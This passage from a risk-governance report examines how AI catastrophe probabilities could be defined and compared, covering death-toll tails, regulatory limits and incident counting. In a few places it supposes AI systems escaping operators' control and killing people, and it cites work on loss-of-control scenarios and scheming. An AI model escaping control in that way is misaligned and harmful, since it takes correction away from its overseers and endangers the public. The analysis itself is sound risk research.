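The margin of 0.1 in a matters more the further the threshold moves. If a is between 1.3 and 1.5, raising the threshold from 50 to 1,000 deaths reduces the probability by a factor of between 49 and 89. Raising it from 50 to a million reduces the probability by a factor of between 390,000 and 2.8 million.

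The choice of data matters even more. In the Global Terrorism Database, which defines terrorism more broadly, Clauset and Woodard got a density exponent of 2.91 ± 0.22 for attacks with at least 39 deaths. With a ≈ 1.9, the probability falls about 300-fold when the threshold moves from 50 to 1,000 deaths. But the power law fitted this database poorly, perhaps because so many of its death tolls are round numbers, and many of their resampled fits again clustered near 2.4. Attacks before 1998 in their main database were mostly international and had a density exponent of only 1.92. With a = 0.92, the probability falls about 16-fold. So even for terrorism, with thousands of recorded attacks, moving the threshold from 50 to 1,000 deaths could reduce the probability anywhere from 16-fold to 300-fold.

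Wars have a much heavier tail than terrorist attacks. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, estimated a density exponent of 1.53 ± 0.07 from the 51 wars between 1823 and 2003 with at least 7,061 battle deaths, so *a* is about 0.53, close to the first row of the table. At that value, a war with more than a million battle deaths is only about 11 times rarer than one with more than 10,000. If the terrorism exponent held at those sizes, the same increase in deaths would make an attack about 630 times rarer. The curve also differs by type of war, since *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) finds that civil wars are generally smaller than interstate wars and that fewer of them are very large.

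It's unclear which of these exponents a government should use for AI. A bombing that a terrorist plans with a model's help probably belongs on the terrorism curve. Clauset and Woodard report that attacks with unconventional weapons have a heavier tail than attacks with guns, knives or explosives. But chemical and biological attacks have been rare at every size, so they contribute only about a 2% chance of a 9/11-sized attack over the 40 years, compared with 37% for explosives. If AI made biological attacks easier, the curve for all attacks might become flatter as well as higher, and an exponent from past attacks would then understate the chance of a million deaths.

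Two countries could share an exponent and still face very different risks, because the exponent doesn't determine the height of the curve, which depends on how many attacks there are. For 2012 to 2021, Clauset and Woodard forecast a 19% to 46% chance of another attack on the scale of 9/11 if about 2,000 deadly attacks a year continued, but only 4% to 12% if there were 400 a year.

### Beyond the data

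A million deaths is more than 350 times the toll of the largest attack in Clauset and Woodard's data, which killed 2,749 people. A curve that fits well up to a few thousand deaths can be badly wrong at a million. Clauset and Woodard fitted a power law, a log-normal and a stretched exponential, and could not tell from the data which was right. At 2,749 deaths, the power law gives a probability per attack about three times that of the log-normal. The gap widens at higher tolls because both alternatives eventually fall faster than any power law.

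The estimated probability also depends on where the fitted curve starts. Clauset and Woodard show that a power law with their exponent starting at one death would imply that 4% of deadly attacks kill 10 or more people, but the actual share was 7.5%. That simpler model puts the chance of a 9/11-sized attack at 18%, while starting the curve at 10 deaths gives 32%.

In their *Rejoinder* (2014) to comments on the paper, Clauset and Woodard nevertheless write that the regularity of the global pattern suggests that much smaller attacks can reveal how likely large ones are. If this were true of AI, governments could estimate the chance of a catastrophe from reports of small AI incidents. But the method assumes that the process behind the attacks stays roughly the same, and Clauset and Woodard doubt that it does in the long term, partly because technology changes. Frontier AI changes much faster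 than the means of terrorism did between 1968 and 2007.

AI harm may not have a smooth tail at all. Suppose that a loss of control ends in one of two ways: either people regain control after little harm, or everyone dies. The probability of more than 50 deaths is then the same as the probability of more than a million, and moving the threshold changes nothing. A country that faces both misuse and loss of control would have a curve that falls steeply and then levels off. In this made-up example, misuse follows a power law with a = 1.4 and all figures cover the same decade:

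| More than | Misuse | Loss of control | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 deaths | 1% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 deaths | 0.015% | 0.1% | 0.115% |
| 1 million deaths | 0.000001% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

An analyst who knew only the 1.1% and the exponent for terrorism would convert the 1.1% to a probability of about 1 in 95 million at a threshold of a million deaths, but the true probability in this example is 1 in 1,000.

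Loss of control may not be so all-or-nothing. A system might kill several hundred people by disrupting hospitals or power grids before its operators shut it down, and outcomes like this would fill in the middle of the curve. But the example requires only a small chance that an escaped system can't be stopped, and data on small incidents would be little help in estimating that chance.

Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, gives a mathematical version of the sudden jump. In his toy model, some property of an AI system, such as its computing power or independence, varies at random around a critical value. The loss is zero below that value, and above it the system jumps to a new, harmful state. If the loss becomes enormous as soon as the system crosses the critical value, the probability of any very large loss is nearly equal to the probability of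 crossing. Moving the loss threshold within the range that matters then barely changes the probability, and countries would do better to estimate the chance of crossing than to argue about where to set the threshold.

Perrier also describes a case in which the loss grows as a power of the distance beyond the critical value. This can produce a power-law tail, but only if very large overshoots are common enough. He presents both cases as parts of one theorem, but they require opposite assumptions. Just past the critical value, the loss starts near zero in this case and is unlimited in the other. He has no data to show which is closer to real AI systems, or whether a critical value exists, so the model is useful mainly for showing that a smooth tail is an assumption.

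An exponent for AI calculated from the following two sets of forecasts means very little, although it looks plausible. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody takes extra measures against AI risks. Saeri and colleagues also mention forecasting tournaments that used a stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths, and produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. That threshold is 800 times higher than the survey's and the probability is between about 60 and 2,150 times lower, so a would be between 0.6 and 1.1. Saeri and colleagues themselves call the comparison difficult. Different people answered the two sets of questions, and the survey also counted financial losses above $100 billion and damage to institutions on the scale of a civilisation, so an expert could have been thinking of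 a catastrophe in which nobody died.

If a government needs figures for both 50 deaths and a million, it should estimate each separately instead of calculating one from the other. Converting a figure for 50 deaths to one for 1,000 is more defensible for terrorist misuse, as long as the government states the exponent and its source.

### Limits that tighten with severity

Regulators of other dangerous activities often set limits for several sizes of accident at once. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) note in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that risk thresholds for deaths usually combine several pairs of likelihood and severity, which regulators can draw as a line on an F-N diagram. An activity's estimated risk curve has to stay below that line. The capability thresholds that most AI developers use instead don't tighten as the possible number of deaths grows.

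How steeply such a line should fall is a moral and political choice. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, a forum post that collects official limits, explains that a slope of −1 on the chart in the US Bureau of Reclamation's dam guidelines means a constant expected loss of life per year. An accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. A steeper line means society is more averse to one large disaster than to many small ones with the same total toll. If the limit for 10 deaths is 1 in 10,000 a year, a slope of −1 makes it 1 in a million for 1,000 deaths, and a slope of −2 makes it 1 in 100 million. American guidance on aircraft design also tightens with severity. A failure with minor effects may have a probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 per flight hour, but a catastrophic one must stay below 1 in a billion.

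Regulators disagree widely about how often an accident with 1,000 deaths is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues cite a 2020 survey by Ehrhart and others in which the acceptable frequency ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year, a 100,000-fold difference. For the transport of dangerous substances, Britain's Health and Safety Commission treats 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable and 1 in a million as acceptable. For fixed installations and tunnels, the Swiss Federal Office for the Environment sets those limits at 1 in a billion and 1 in 100 billion. Some of the gap may reflect what each limit covers, since a country's entire traffic in dangerous goods poses more danger than one tunnel.

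A country can meet a limit at one size of disaster and break it at another. Suppose a government accepts a 1% risk per decade of a disaster that kills more than 50 people, and lowers the limit tenfold for each tenfold rise in deaths (a slope of −1). Its AI risk at 50 deaths is 0.5%, half the limit, but that risk falls only with the square root of the death toll (an exponent of 0.5). At a million deaths the limit is 1 in 2 million, while the risk is about 1 in 28,000, or 70 times too high. If the government published only its figure for 50 deaths, it would appear to be within its own limit.

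In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent extended this kind of scaling to the death of everyone on Earth. He was responding to a debate about whether a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would start a reaction and consume the planet. One group of physicists argued from astronomical observations that the probability was below 2 in 100 million over the collider's ten years, and called this bound "safe and stringent". Kent multiplied it by the 6 billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. He doubted that anyone would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people.

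Kent then compared the collider with British policy on nuclear waste. The National Radiological Protection Board wanted operators to keep reducing the risk of serious harm until it was below 1 in a million a year. The people most exposed typically number between a few and a few hundred, and Kent used the example of an event that kills about five of them. Killing everyone would be about a billion times worse, so a consistent limit would be about a billion times lower, at 10^−15 (one in a million billion) a year. These two limits lie on a line with a slope of −1 from five deaths to 6 billion. For 1,000 deaths, the line gives a limit of 1 in 200 million a year, which is inside the range that Ehrhart and others found.

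Kent argued that the real limit should be lower still because people are generally risk-averse, so a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certainty of killing the expected number. This partly answers Kaplan and Garrick's objection to multiplying probability by consequence, because he treats the product as a minimum for how seriously to take a risk. He then counted future generations. If 10 billion people lived at any one time, for 100 years each, over the billion years that the Earth has left, the loss would be 10^17 lives. This is about 10 million times the present population, and it lowers the limit to 10^−22 a year.

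These figures are very sensitive to the slope. If the line from five deaths to 6 billion had a slope of −1.2 instead of −1, the limit would be about 10^−17 before counting any future lives. Nobody designed the radiation limit to be extrapolated that far, and few people could say whether they prefer a slope of −1 or −1.2.

Kent discusses several objections himself. The most obvious is that he leaves out an experiment's benefits, such as discoveries that might save many lives. He partly agrees, but replies that benefits can only justify a risk, not make it negligible. Another objection is that nobody could meet such strict limits. He thinks it is too early to assume this, and says further research could have considerably tightened the bounds on the collider's risk.

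Others would accept a human-made risk of extinction if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, which Kent puts at between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion a year. This "asteroid test" allows a risk about a million times higher than his scaled radiation limit. Kent rejects it because one danger doesn't justify adding another that people could easily avoid, though he admits many thoughtful people find some version of the test reasonable.

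## Which deaths and losses are counted, and where?

A curve of frequency against deaths is only useful if everyone counts deaths the same way. Two governments could both adopt California's threshold of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion and still disagree about whether a disaster had crossed it. For example, only one of them might count victims abroad, people who die of their injuries a year later, and the sales that companies lose while their computers are down.

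### The price of a life

Most definitions of catastrophe set two thresholds, a number of people and a sum of money, and a loss qualifies once it passes either. Dividing the money by the number of people gives the damage that the definition equates with one victim. SB 53 sets its thresholds at $1 billion and 50 people, or $20 million per victim. Legislators may never have done this division, but they doubled the figure from $10 million when they cut the July 2025 draft's threshold of 100 people to 50 and left the $1 billion unchanged.

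Governments put a price on preventing a death when they decide which safety measures are worth paying for. They use the value of a statistical life, which economists derive from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If each of 100,000 people would pay $132 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13.2 million to prevent one death on average. The US Department of Transportation used $13.2 million for 2023, and the last column of the table divides each money limb by that figure.

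| Definition | People | Money | Money per person | Deaths worth the same sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 50 killed or seriously injured | $1 billion | $20 million | 76 |
| An illustrative middle threshold | 1,000 killed | $100 billion | $100 million | 7,600 |
| Bostrom and Ćirković | 10 million killed | $10 trillion | $1 million | 760,000 |
| Saeri and colleagues | 1 million killed | $100 billion | $100,000 | 7,600 |

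California's thresholds for deaths and financial losses are fairly close together by this measure. Those in the expert survey by Saeri and colleagues are far apart, because the survey ranks a $100 billion loss, equivalent to about 7,600 lives by this measure, with a million deaths. MIT FutureTech, a research group, has published the survey's five-level scale, which is also inconsistent from one level to the next. The "substantial" level ranks 1 to 99 casualties with losses of $1 million to $100 million, or about $1 million per casualty, which is ten times the rate at the top level. The "severe" level ends at $10 billion and the "catastrophic" level starts at $100 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fits neither.

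A catastrophe may involve no deaths under any definition that financial loss alone can meet. Where a definition sets separate thresholds for casualties and financial loss, which one is crossed first depends on the disaster. In February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit without hurting anyone. Had a frontier model done this with no meaningful human oversight, the loss would have been large enough to meet California's definition.

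A threshold set in money also gives more weight to disasters in places where property is expensive. Hurricane Katrina killed about 1,400 people in 2005 and caused about $125 billion in damage, or roughly $90 million per death. The 2010 earthquake in Haiti killed at least 100,000 people and cost about $8 billion, or at most $80,000 per death. On the survey's scale, Katrina was catastrophic and the earthquake was only severe. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) criticised Anthropic's first policy for not rigorously justifying its thresholds, and asked what principles should guide the valuation of human life across different regions, a question the policy doesn't address.

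Converting every death into money would not solve the problem, because governments put different values on preventing a death. Britain's official figure for a road death is roughly £2 million, a fraction of the American one, so the same attack would be counted as several times worse in the United States than in Britain. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) measure biological harm in casualties because they think converting it to dollars would add a number that people could dispute.

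Money is least suitable as a measure of severity for the largest disasters. In the *Loss of Control Playbook* for Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed 130 works and found 12 loss-of-control scenarios concrete enough to put a dollar figure on. They used economic impact as a proxy for severity, and their estimates run from $30 billion to about $550 trillion for human extinction. Spread over 8 billion people, $550 trillion is about $69,000 each, or half of 1% of the American value of a statistical life. They admit that economic impact may not be the perfect proxy. It seems reasonable for ranking power cuts and hacks, but for extinction the figure mostly reflects how much the world economy can lose.

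### One incident or a year's total

Insurers calculate two probabilities for disasters. The occurrence exceedance probability is the chance that the largest single event in a year costs more than a given amount, and the aggregate exceedance probability is the chance that all the year's events together do.

If a country had 40 AI-assisted attacks a year and each killed ten people, 400 people would die annually. That is eight times the number in California's threshold, though no single attack would come near it. As long as attacks got no bigger, the yearly probability of a catastrophe would be 0% under a single-incident rule but nearly 100% if officials added up the year's deaths.

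A year's total can't be smaller than its largest event, so the aggregate probability is always at least as high as the single-event probability. The two are almost equal in a country where the main risk is one rare, enormous attack. They differ most for frequent, small harms such as phishing, email fraud and common malware, which make up most of the yearly cyber losses that Anterola and colleagues compare with SB 53's $1 billion threshold.

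The single-incident rule fits the ordinary meaning of "catastrophe". More than a million people die on the world's roads every year, but few would call that a catastrophe in the way they would a bomb or an epidemic. Investigators can also trace one event to its cause more easily than a rise in a national total. However, the rule excludes the slow harms that worry Kasirzadeh, such as AI-powered misinformation gradually destroying trust in institutions, or harm from many models that each stay below the threshold but together cross it. A government that reports only single incidents should say that it has left these out.

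Even supporters of the rule need to know where one incident ends and the next begins. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that neither California's law nor New York's defines the general term "incident". Insurers have fought in court over a similar word, "occurrence". After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the leaseholder of the World Trade Center argued that the two plane strikes were two occurrences, each with about $3.5 billion of cover, while his insurers said there was only one. Juries found one occurrence under some policies and two under others, largely because some policies defined the word and others didn't.

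A pandemic that starts with one release of a virus looks like one incident, even if people go on dying for years. It's harder to count the incidents if a group releases the virus in five cities over a month, or if a model gives the same instructions to three unconnected groups. SB 53 refers to a single incident "involving a frontier model" that gives expert-level help with a weapon. A lawyer could argue that the help is the incident and includes every later attack, or that each release is a separate incident. The July draft's phrase "scheme, or course of conduct" would have avoided some of this argument.

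Cyberattacks are even easier to divide. Imagine that a model finds a flaw in software used by 500 hospitals, that five gangs exploit it over six weeks, and that two patients die at each hospital:

- Grouped by cause, this is one incident with 1,000 deaths.
- Grouped by attacker, it is five incidents, with 200 deaths each if the gangs are equally active.
- Grouped by victim, it is 500 incidents with two deaths each, and none comes close to 50.

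Reinsurers, which insure insurers, often deal with this through an "hours clause", which treats all losses from the same hazard within a fixed period, commonly 72 or 168 hours, as one event. A 168-hour window would split the hospital attacks into six events averaging about 167 deaths each. The clause suits storms, which pass within days. For AI, grouping by cause is probably better, because attackers can wait a month between strikes and one flaw or set of instructions may be behind them all. States would still have to agree how far back to trace the cause.

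### Victims at home and victims abroad

The definitions in AGORA's copy of SB 53 set no territorial limit, so 60 deaths in Canada could be enough to meet California's definition of a catastrophe. The *Strategic National Risk Assessment* (2011), in which the US Department of Homeland Security listed the events it considered serious enough to matter nationally, covers only the United States. A wildfire, for example, has to occur there to be counted.

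An AI model's developer, the attacker who uses it and the victims may all be in different countries. Suppose a company in country A builds a model, and attackers in country B use it to make a weapon that kills 5,000 people in country C and 200 in country A. If every country uses a threshold of 1,000 deaths, whether a country counts the attack as a catastrophe depends on which deaths its national figures include.

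| What a state counts | Whose figure includes this attack |
|---|---|
| Deaths at home | C |
| Deaths anywhere, from models built at home | A |
| Deaths anywhere, from attacks launched at home | B |
| Deaths anywhere, from any model | A, B, C and every other state |

A country with a large AI industry has a reason to prefer the first row, which leaves out most of the harm its companies cause abroad, while its neighbours would prefer the second. Both figures are correct, but a table that took A's number from the first row and C's from the second would not count this attack at all.

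Counting only deaths at home can also miss a large attack that crosses no national threshold. If an attack kills 900 people in each of ten countries, 9,000 people die, but none of the ten governments counts a catastrophe at a threshold of 1,000. Adding up national figures can also overstate the risk. If 50 countries each face a 1% chance of a catastrophe at home, all from a single pandemic that would hit them all, adding their figures gives 50% when the real chance is 1%.

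The last row is the simplest choice for comparing governments' judgement, since they would all be estimating the same thing. But it would show little about which country is in most danger. Citizens who want to know that need a figure for deaths in their own country, and governments negotiating about each other's companies need a figure for models built in each country.

### Fixed and relative thresholds

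Fifty deaths are a larger share of a small country's population than of a big one's. Bahrain and France both signed the Paris Call on AI safety, but France has more than 40 times as many people. In Bahrain, 50 deaths would be about 1 in 32,000 people. The same share would be about 2,100 deaths in France and more than 40,000 in China.

The EU's Solidarity Fund, which helps member states after disasters, uses both a fixed and a relative threshold. A natural disaster counts as major if the direct damage exceeds €3 billion in 2011 prices or 0.6% of the country's gross national income. The lower threshold applies, which is the fixed sum for any country with an income above €500 billion. For a country with an income of €20 billion, the threshold is €120 million. For one with an income of €4 trillion, it is €3 billion, because 0.6% would be €24 billion.

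The EU's rules on digital failures at financial firms, known as DORA, have a similar design. According to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026), one trigger is an incident that affects more than 10% of a firm's users or more than 100,000 clients. A small bank will reach the percentage first, but a bank with millions of clients will reach the fixed number first.

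Relative thresholds are useful for deciding who needs help. Haiti's earthquake cost more than the country produced in a year, while Katrina's damage was about 1% of American output. The survey's scale ranks Katrina higher, but it would rank Haiti higher if it measured losses against national income. But a relative threshold for deaths is hard to defend in a comparison between countries, because it would let a Chinese official leave out an attack that killed 40,000 people and require a Bahraini official to include one that killed 51.

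Fixed numbers may also be easier to agree on. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) expects an AI catastrophe to cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. It describes this as consistent with both SB 53 and the most severe tier of China's national plan for natural disaster relief. The match is loose, since "casualties" can mean only the dead or both the dead and injured, but it suggests that American and Chinese officials would not start from completely different scales.

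### Injuries and late deaths

California counts a serious injury the same as a death, but SB 53's definitions don't explain what makes an injury serious. The EU AI Act has a similar gap. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* objects that the Act's phrase "serious harm to a person's health" presupposes a measurable threshold that developers don't have. One country could count anyone who spends a night in hospital, while another could count only people with permanent disabilities.

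British security officials set separate thresholds for deaths and casualties. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how outside reviewers of a Google DeepMind safety argument had to write their own definition of severe harm because the company had not supplied one. They drew on a scale from the UK's National Protective Security Authority, where a severe incident kills 101 to 1,000 people or causes thousands of casualties. The casualty threshold is therefore roughly ten times the death threshold. The US Department of Transportation uses about the same ratio, valuing the prevention of a serious injury at around a tenth of the prevention of a death. By that ratio, an event that barely meets California's threshold could involve 51 deaths, or 51 serious injuries equivalent to about five deaths.

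Psychological harm may not count at all. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* gives the example of a data breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users but falls below both of California's limits.

Some victims die long after the event. About 30 workers and firefighters died within months of the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986. In 2005 a group of UN agencies and governments estimated that radiation might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed. Chernobyl would fall short of a 50-death threshold if only the early deaths counted, but the 4,000 figure would put it above a threshold of 1,000. Road safety statisticians avoid this problem by counting only deaths within 30 days of a crash, but a 30-day limit would exclude most victims of radiation and many victims of a slow epidemic.

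Officials may also disagree about what caused a death. For 2020 and 2021, India reported about 480,000 deaths from Covid-19. The World Health Organization estimated about 4.7 million by comparing all deaths with the number expected without the pandemic, and India rejected the method. The same problem would arise after an AI-assisted attack on hospitals, because many of the victims would be patients whose treatment came too late. A count based on death certificates would probably miss these deaths, which an estimate of excess deaths would include.

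### Property damage and wider losses

SB 53's monetary threshold counts only property damage or loss. The law's definition of property includes intangible property, which should cover stolen cryptocurrency and perhaps data. The threshold probably doesn't count wages and sales lost while a system is down. A pandemic that closed half the world's shops and factories would destroy very little property, so it would have to qualify by the number of people it killed or seriously injured.

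Other definitions are wider. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) published criteria for AI "tripwires", capabilities that should trigger stronger safeguards. The criteria require either a nontrivial likelihood of total damages to society above $100 billion or a substantial likelihood of damages above $10 billion. They include no threshold for deaths, so deaths would count only if analysts converted them into money.

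The US government has used different thresholds for different types of event in one document. As Stix and colleagues report, the *Strategic National Risk Assessment* treats earthquakes, floods, hurricanes, wildfires and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure as national-level events if they cause more than $100 million in direct economic losses. A cyberattack on data qualifies only if it causes losses of at least $1 billion. A later working draft, from 2015, defines such a cyberattack as one that seriously compromises the integrity or availability of data. For tsunamis, the 2011 assessment described a wave of about 50 feet hitting the Pacific coast instead of giving a loss threshold.

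These measures can classify the same attack differently. Suppose an AI system corrupts the records of several large American banks and stops payments for a week. Nobody dies, but the banks lose $200 million in damaged equipment and stolen funds, their customers lose $3 billion in business, and the whole economy loses $30 billion. The attack is too small to be catastrophic under California's definition, but it is a national-level event under the federal threshold for attacks on data. It exceeds the lower Carnegie threshold but not the higher one.

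Published totals for cybercrime also mix different kinds of loss. Anterola and colleagues rely on an estimate of $500 billion a year worldwide, which includes what organisations spend on defence but excludes stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations. SB 53 would exclude the defence spending and might well include stolen intellectual property.

Inflation also lowers the real value of a monetary threshold over time. Stix and colleagues adjusted the 2011 federal threshold of $1 billion to about $1.4 billion for inflation. If prices rise as much over the next 14 years, California's $1 billion threshold will be worth about $700 million in today's money. The death threshold will stay the same, so the implied dollar value of each death will fall from $20 million to $14 million.

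### Losses without a number

Some people fear that AI could end democracy in a country, or everywhere, without killing anyone. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, note that the European Commission decided it could not express the Act's effect on fundamental rights in money. Courts sometimes award money for individual violations, but nobody can work out the value of free elections by adding up such awards. In one case the paper cites, EU judges awarded a man €400 because the Commission had unlawfully sent his personal data to another country. At that rate, the same violation would have to affect 2.5 million people to reach €1 billion.

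Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking these harms instead of pricing them. An ordinal scale orders outcomes by severity without measuring how much worse one is than another. Saeri and colleagues used one in their survey. In the version that MIT FutureTech published, the breakdown of democratic institutions and an authoritarian takeover are "severe", and global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule is "catastrophic". The scale covers ten kinds of harm, including harm to privacy and the environment, and experts had to classify each outcome by the worst level it reached on any of them.

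This lets a survey include losses that a count of deaths would miss, but it puts very different losses under one label. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They also suspect that some experts focused on money because it was easy to quantify.

Leaving these harms out because they are hard to measure would understate the danger, particularly in a country whose government might use AI to stay in power. That government would also prepare the estimate. A separate probability for a specific event, such as the cancellation of a national election, would let outsiders check whether the event happened, whereas the government could decide for itself what counts as "harm to democracy".

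## Is the risk per model, per deployment, per year or cumulative?

Two governments that count the same deaths and losses still have to agree on an exposure unit, such as a model, a deployment or a year. Suppose A and B both report a 1% risk of catastrophe. A's figure is for each new model, and its companies release five models a year. B's figure covers all its models over the next ten years. If A's models cause catastrophes independently of one another, the 50 models it releases over the decade have an almost 40% chance of causing at least one, compared with 1% for B's models.

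### Four units for four decisions

A per-model estimate gives the probability that one particular model causes a catastrophe, over its whole life or within a stated period. It suits release decisions, in which a company or regulator can approve or block that model. But it doesn't account for the number of models in a country. Suppose country A has three models with a 1% risk each and country B has 60 with a 0.2% risk each. Each of A's models is five times as dangerous as each of B's, but if the risks are independent, the chance that at least one model causes a catastrophe is about 3% in A and 11% in B.

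A deployment is one way of making a model available to a group of users. The same model can have several deployments with very different risks:

- With internal use, only the developer's staff and automated systems run the model. Outsiders can't misuse it unless they steal it or break in, but it could still escape its operators' control.
- With paid access, customers send requests to the company's servers. The company can refuse requests, look for signs of misuse and switch the model off.
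- With open weights, the company publishes the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone can then run it privately and train away its safeguards, and the company can't take it back.

A per-deployment estimate helps a company choose how to release a model. A company might put the risk of its new model at 0.02% for internal use, 0.1% for paid access and 1% for open weights (invented figures), and decide to sell access but keep the weights private. A single per-model figure would not help with that choice. But the per-deployment figure hides scale, since a trial with 200 testers and an app with 500 million users each count as one deployment. States would also have to decide whether a hospital that installs its own copy of an open model has created a new deployment.

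A per-year estimate gives the probability of at least one catastrophe in a given year from all the models in scope. It suits national planning because governments set budgets annually and already express many other risks, such as flooding, per year. But it doesn't show which models or companies the risk comes from, and one year's figure can't show whether the risk is growing.

A cumulative probability covers a whole period or set of models, and suits irreversible harm. Humanity can't recover from extinction, so what matters is the chance of avoiding it for the entire period. The cumulative figure works less well for disasters that can happen repeatedly. Suppose country A averages one AI disaster with more than 50 deaths every two years, and country B averages two every year. Over ten years, the probability of at least one is 99.3% in A and practically 100% in B, although the expected number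 is five in A and 20 in B. For disasters of that size, the expected number is more informative.

### From one model to many

If each of N models has a probability p of causing a catastrophe, it has a probability 1 − p of not causing one. When the models are independent, multiplying these gives the chance that none of them does. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

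Multiplying p by N gives nearly the same answer as the formula when the combined risk is small. For ten models at 1% each, the formula gives 9.6% and multiplying gives 10%. For 100 models, the formula gives 63% and multiplying gives 100%.

Independence is a strong assumption, because developers use similar training methods and safeguards, and a trick that gets past one company's safeguards may get past another's. If all the models would fail in the same circumstances, the total risk stays near p however many there are. The middle column of the table assumes that half of each model's 1% risk comes from a cause that would affect every model at once, and that the other half is independent.

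| Number of models at 1% each | Independent | Half the risk shared | All fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 5.4% | 1% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 22.6% | 1% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 39.7% | 1% |

If each of 50 models has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does could be anywhere from 1% to 50%, depending on how the models' failures are related.

Estimates can also be related because the estimator is unsure about something that affects every model. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that current safeguards are badly flawed and a 90% chance that they work perfectly. If they are flawed, each model has a 10% risk, so the official's estimate for one model is 1%. For 50 models, the formula gives 39.5%, but the official's total should be just under 10%, because it can't exceed the chance that the safeguards are flawed. Much of the uncertainty about AI risk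 is of this kind, since experts disagree more about how dangerous the technology is in general than about how models differ.

The formula can also underestimate the total risk if p measures only the risk that a model adds. Koessler and colleagues usually prefer this measure, called marginal risk, for dangers such as cyberattacks that exist without AI. Suppose ten companies sell equally capable models, and a terrorist group has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe with the help of any one of them. If one company withdrew its model, the group would use another, so each company could truthfully report that its model adds almost no risk. The sum of the ten reported risks would then be close to zero, even though the models together create a 1% risk. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies might behave recklessly if they assume that their competitors will release dangerous models anyway.

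### From one year to many

The hazard rate, written λ, is the chance of the event per unit of time, given that it has not yet happened. If it stays constant for T years, the cumulative probability is:

P = 1 − e^(−λT)

If the risk of catastrophe is 1% a year, the cumulative probability is 9.6% after ten years and 63% after 100. Any constant annual risk above zero eventually brings the cumulative probability close to 100%, so a cumulative figure is meaningful only with a time horizon.

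Rearranging the formula gives the hazard rate, λ = −ln(1 − P) / T. A 50% risk over ten years corresponds to a hazard rate of 6.9% a year, whereas dividing 50% by ten gives 5%. Simple division is fine when the risk is small and steady. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* lists an American bridge standard that allows a failure probability of about 1 in 4,300 over a bridge's lifetime, or 1 in 320,000 a year. The two differ by a factor of about 75, a typical bridge's design life in years.

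There's less reason to expect a steady rate for AI. Models are becoming more capable and more people use them, while safeguards and defences also change. When the rate varies, the calculation has to use each year's probability separately:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_T)

Suppose a country's yearly risk doubles every year, from 0.1% in the first year to 1.6% in the fifth. The cumulative probability over the five years is about 3.1%, and the yearly average is about 0.6%. The last year is 16 times as dangerous as the first, but neither figure shows this. A country with the same yearly risks in reverse order would have the same cumulative probability and average, though it would be in a much better position at the end.

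The difference grows much larger if someone uses the average to project further ahead. Five more years at the average rate would bring the ten-year total to about 6%. If the yearly risk instead kept doubling, it would pass 50% in the tenth year, and the ten-year total would be about 72%. Risk probably wouldn't double for that long without governments or companies intervening, but a reader who sees only the average can't tell that it has doubled. Publishing each year's figure avoids this problem and takes one more line.

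### How limits per launch let the total grow

A limit on each unit of an activity doesn't limit the activity as a whole. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) used to set separate limits for falling debris, toxic gas and blast waves from each commercial rocket launch. Each limit was 30 in a million, measured in expected public casualties (an average, not a probability). FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) merged them into a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three hazards combined. The total allowed per launch rose only from 90 to 100 in a million, but someone comparing "30 in a million" with "1 in 10,000" might think the FAA had more than tripled the acceptable risk.

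The 2016 rule also relaxed the limits in two less obvious ways. It set separate limits for launch and re-entry, so a mission that involves both can now carry a risk of 1 in 10,000 in each phase. It also told operators to round their results to one significant figure, so a risk of 149 in a million counts as 1 in 10,000. ACTA, a company that analyses launch risks, objected that rounding raised the limit by half. The FAA replied that nobody can estimate the risk precisely enough for the difference to matter. The Delta II rocket had failed nine times in 227 launches, yet valid methods gave estimates from under 2% to over 4% for its chance of failing on one upcoming mission. People estimating AI risk have even less reason to dispute a second significant figure.

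Neither version of the rule limited the number of launches. Ten launches a year at the limit produce 0.001 expected casualties, and 200 produce 0.02. The FAA said in 2016 that it would review the limit periodically and consider the number of launches when it did. The current text, eCFR's *Safety criteria*, still applies to "any launch".

A limit on the risk from each launch can also allow a much higher yearly risk to one person. According to *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, the limit for a single launch is a risk of 1 in a million to the most endangered member of the public. If that person lived beside a site with 100 launches a year, all at the limit, their yearly risk would be 1 in 10,000. Koessler and colleagues report that any yearly risk above that level is "unacceptable" for a member of the public near a British nuclear plant.

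### Satellites, one at a time

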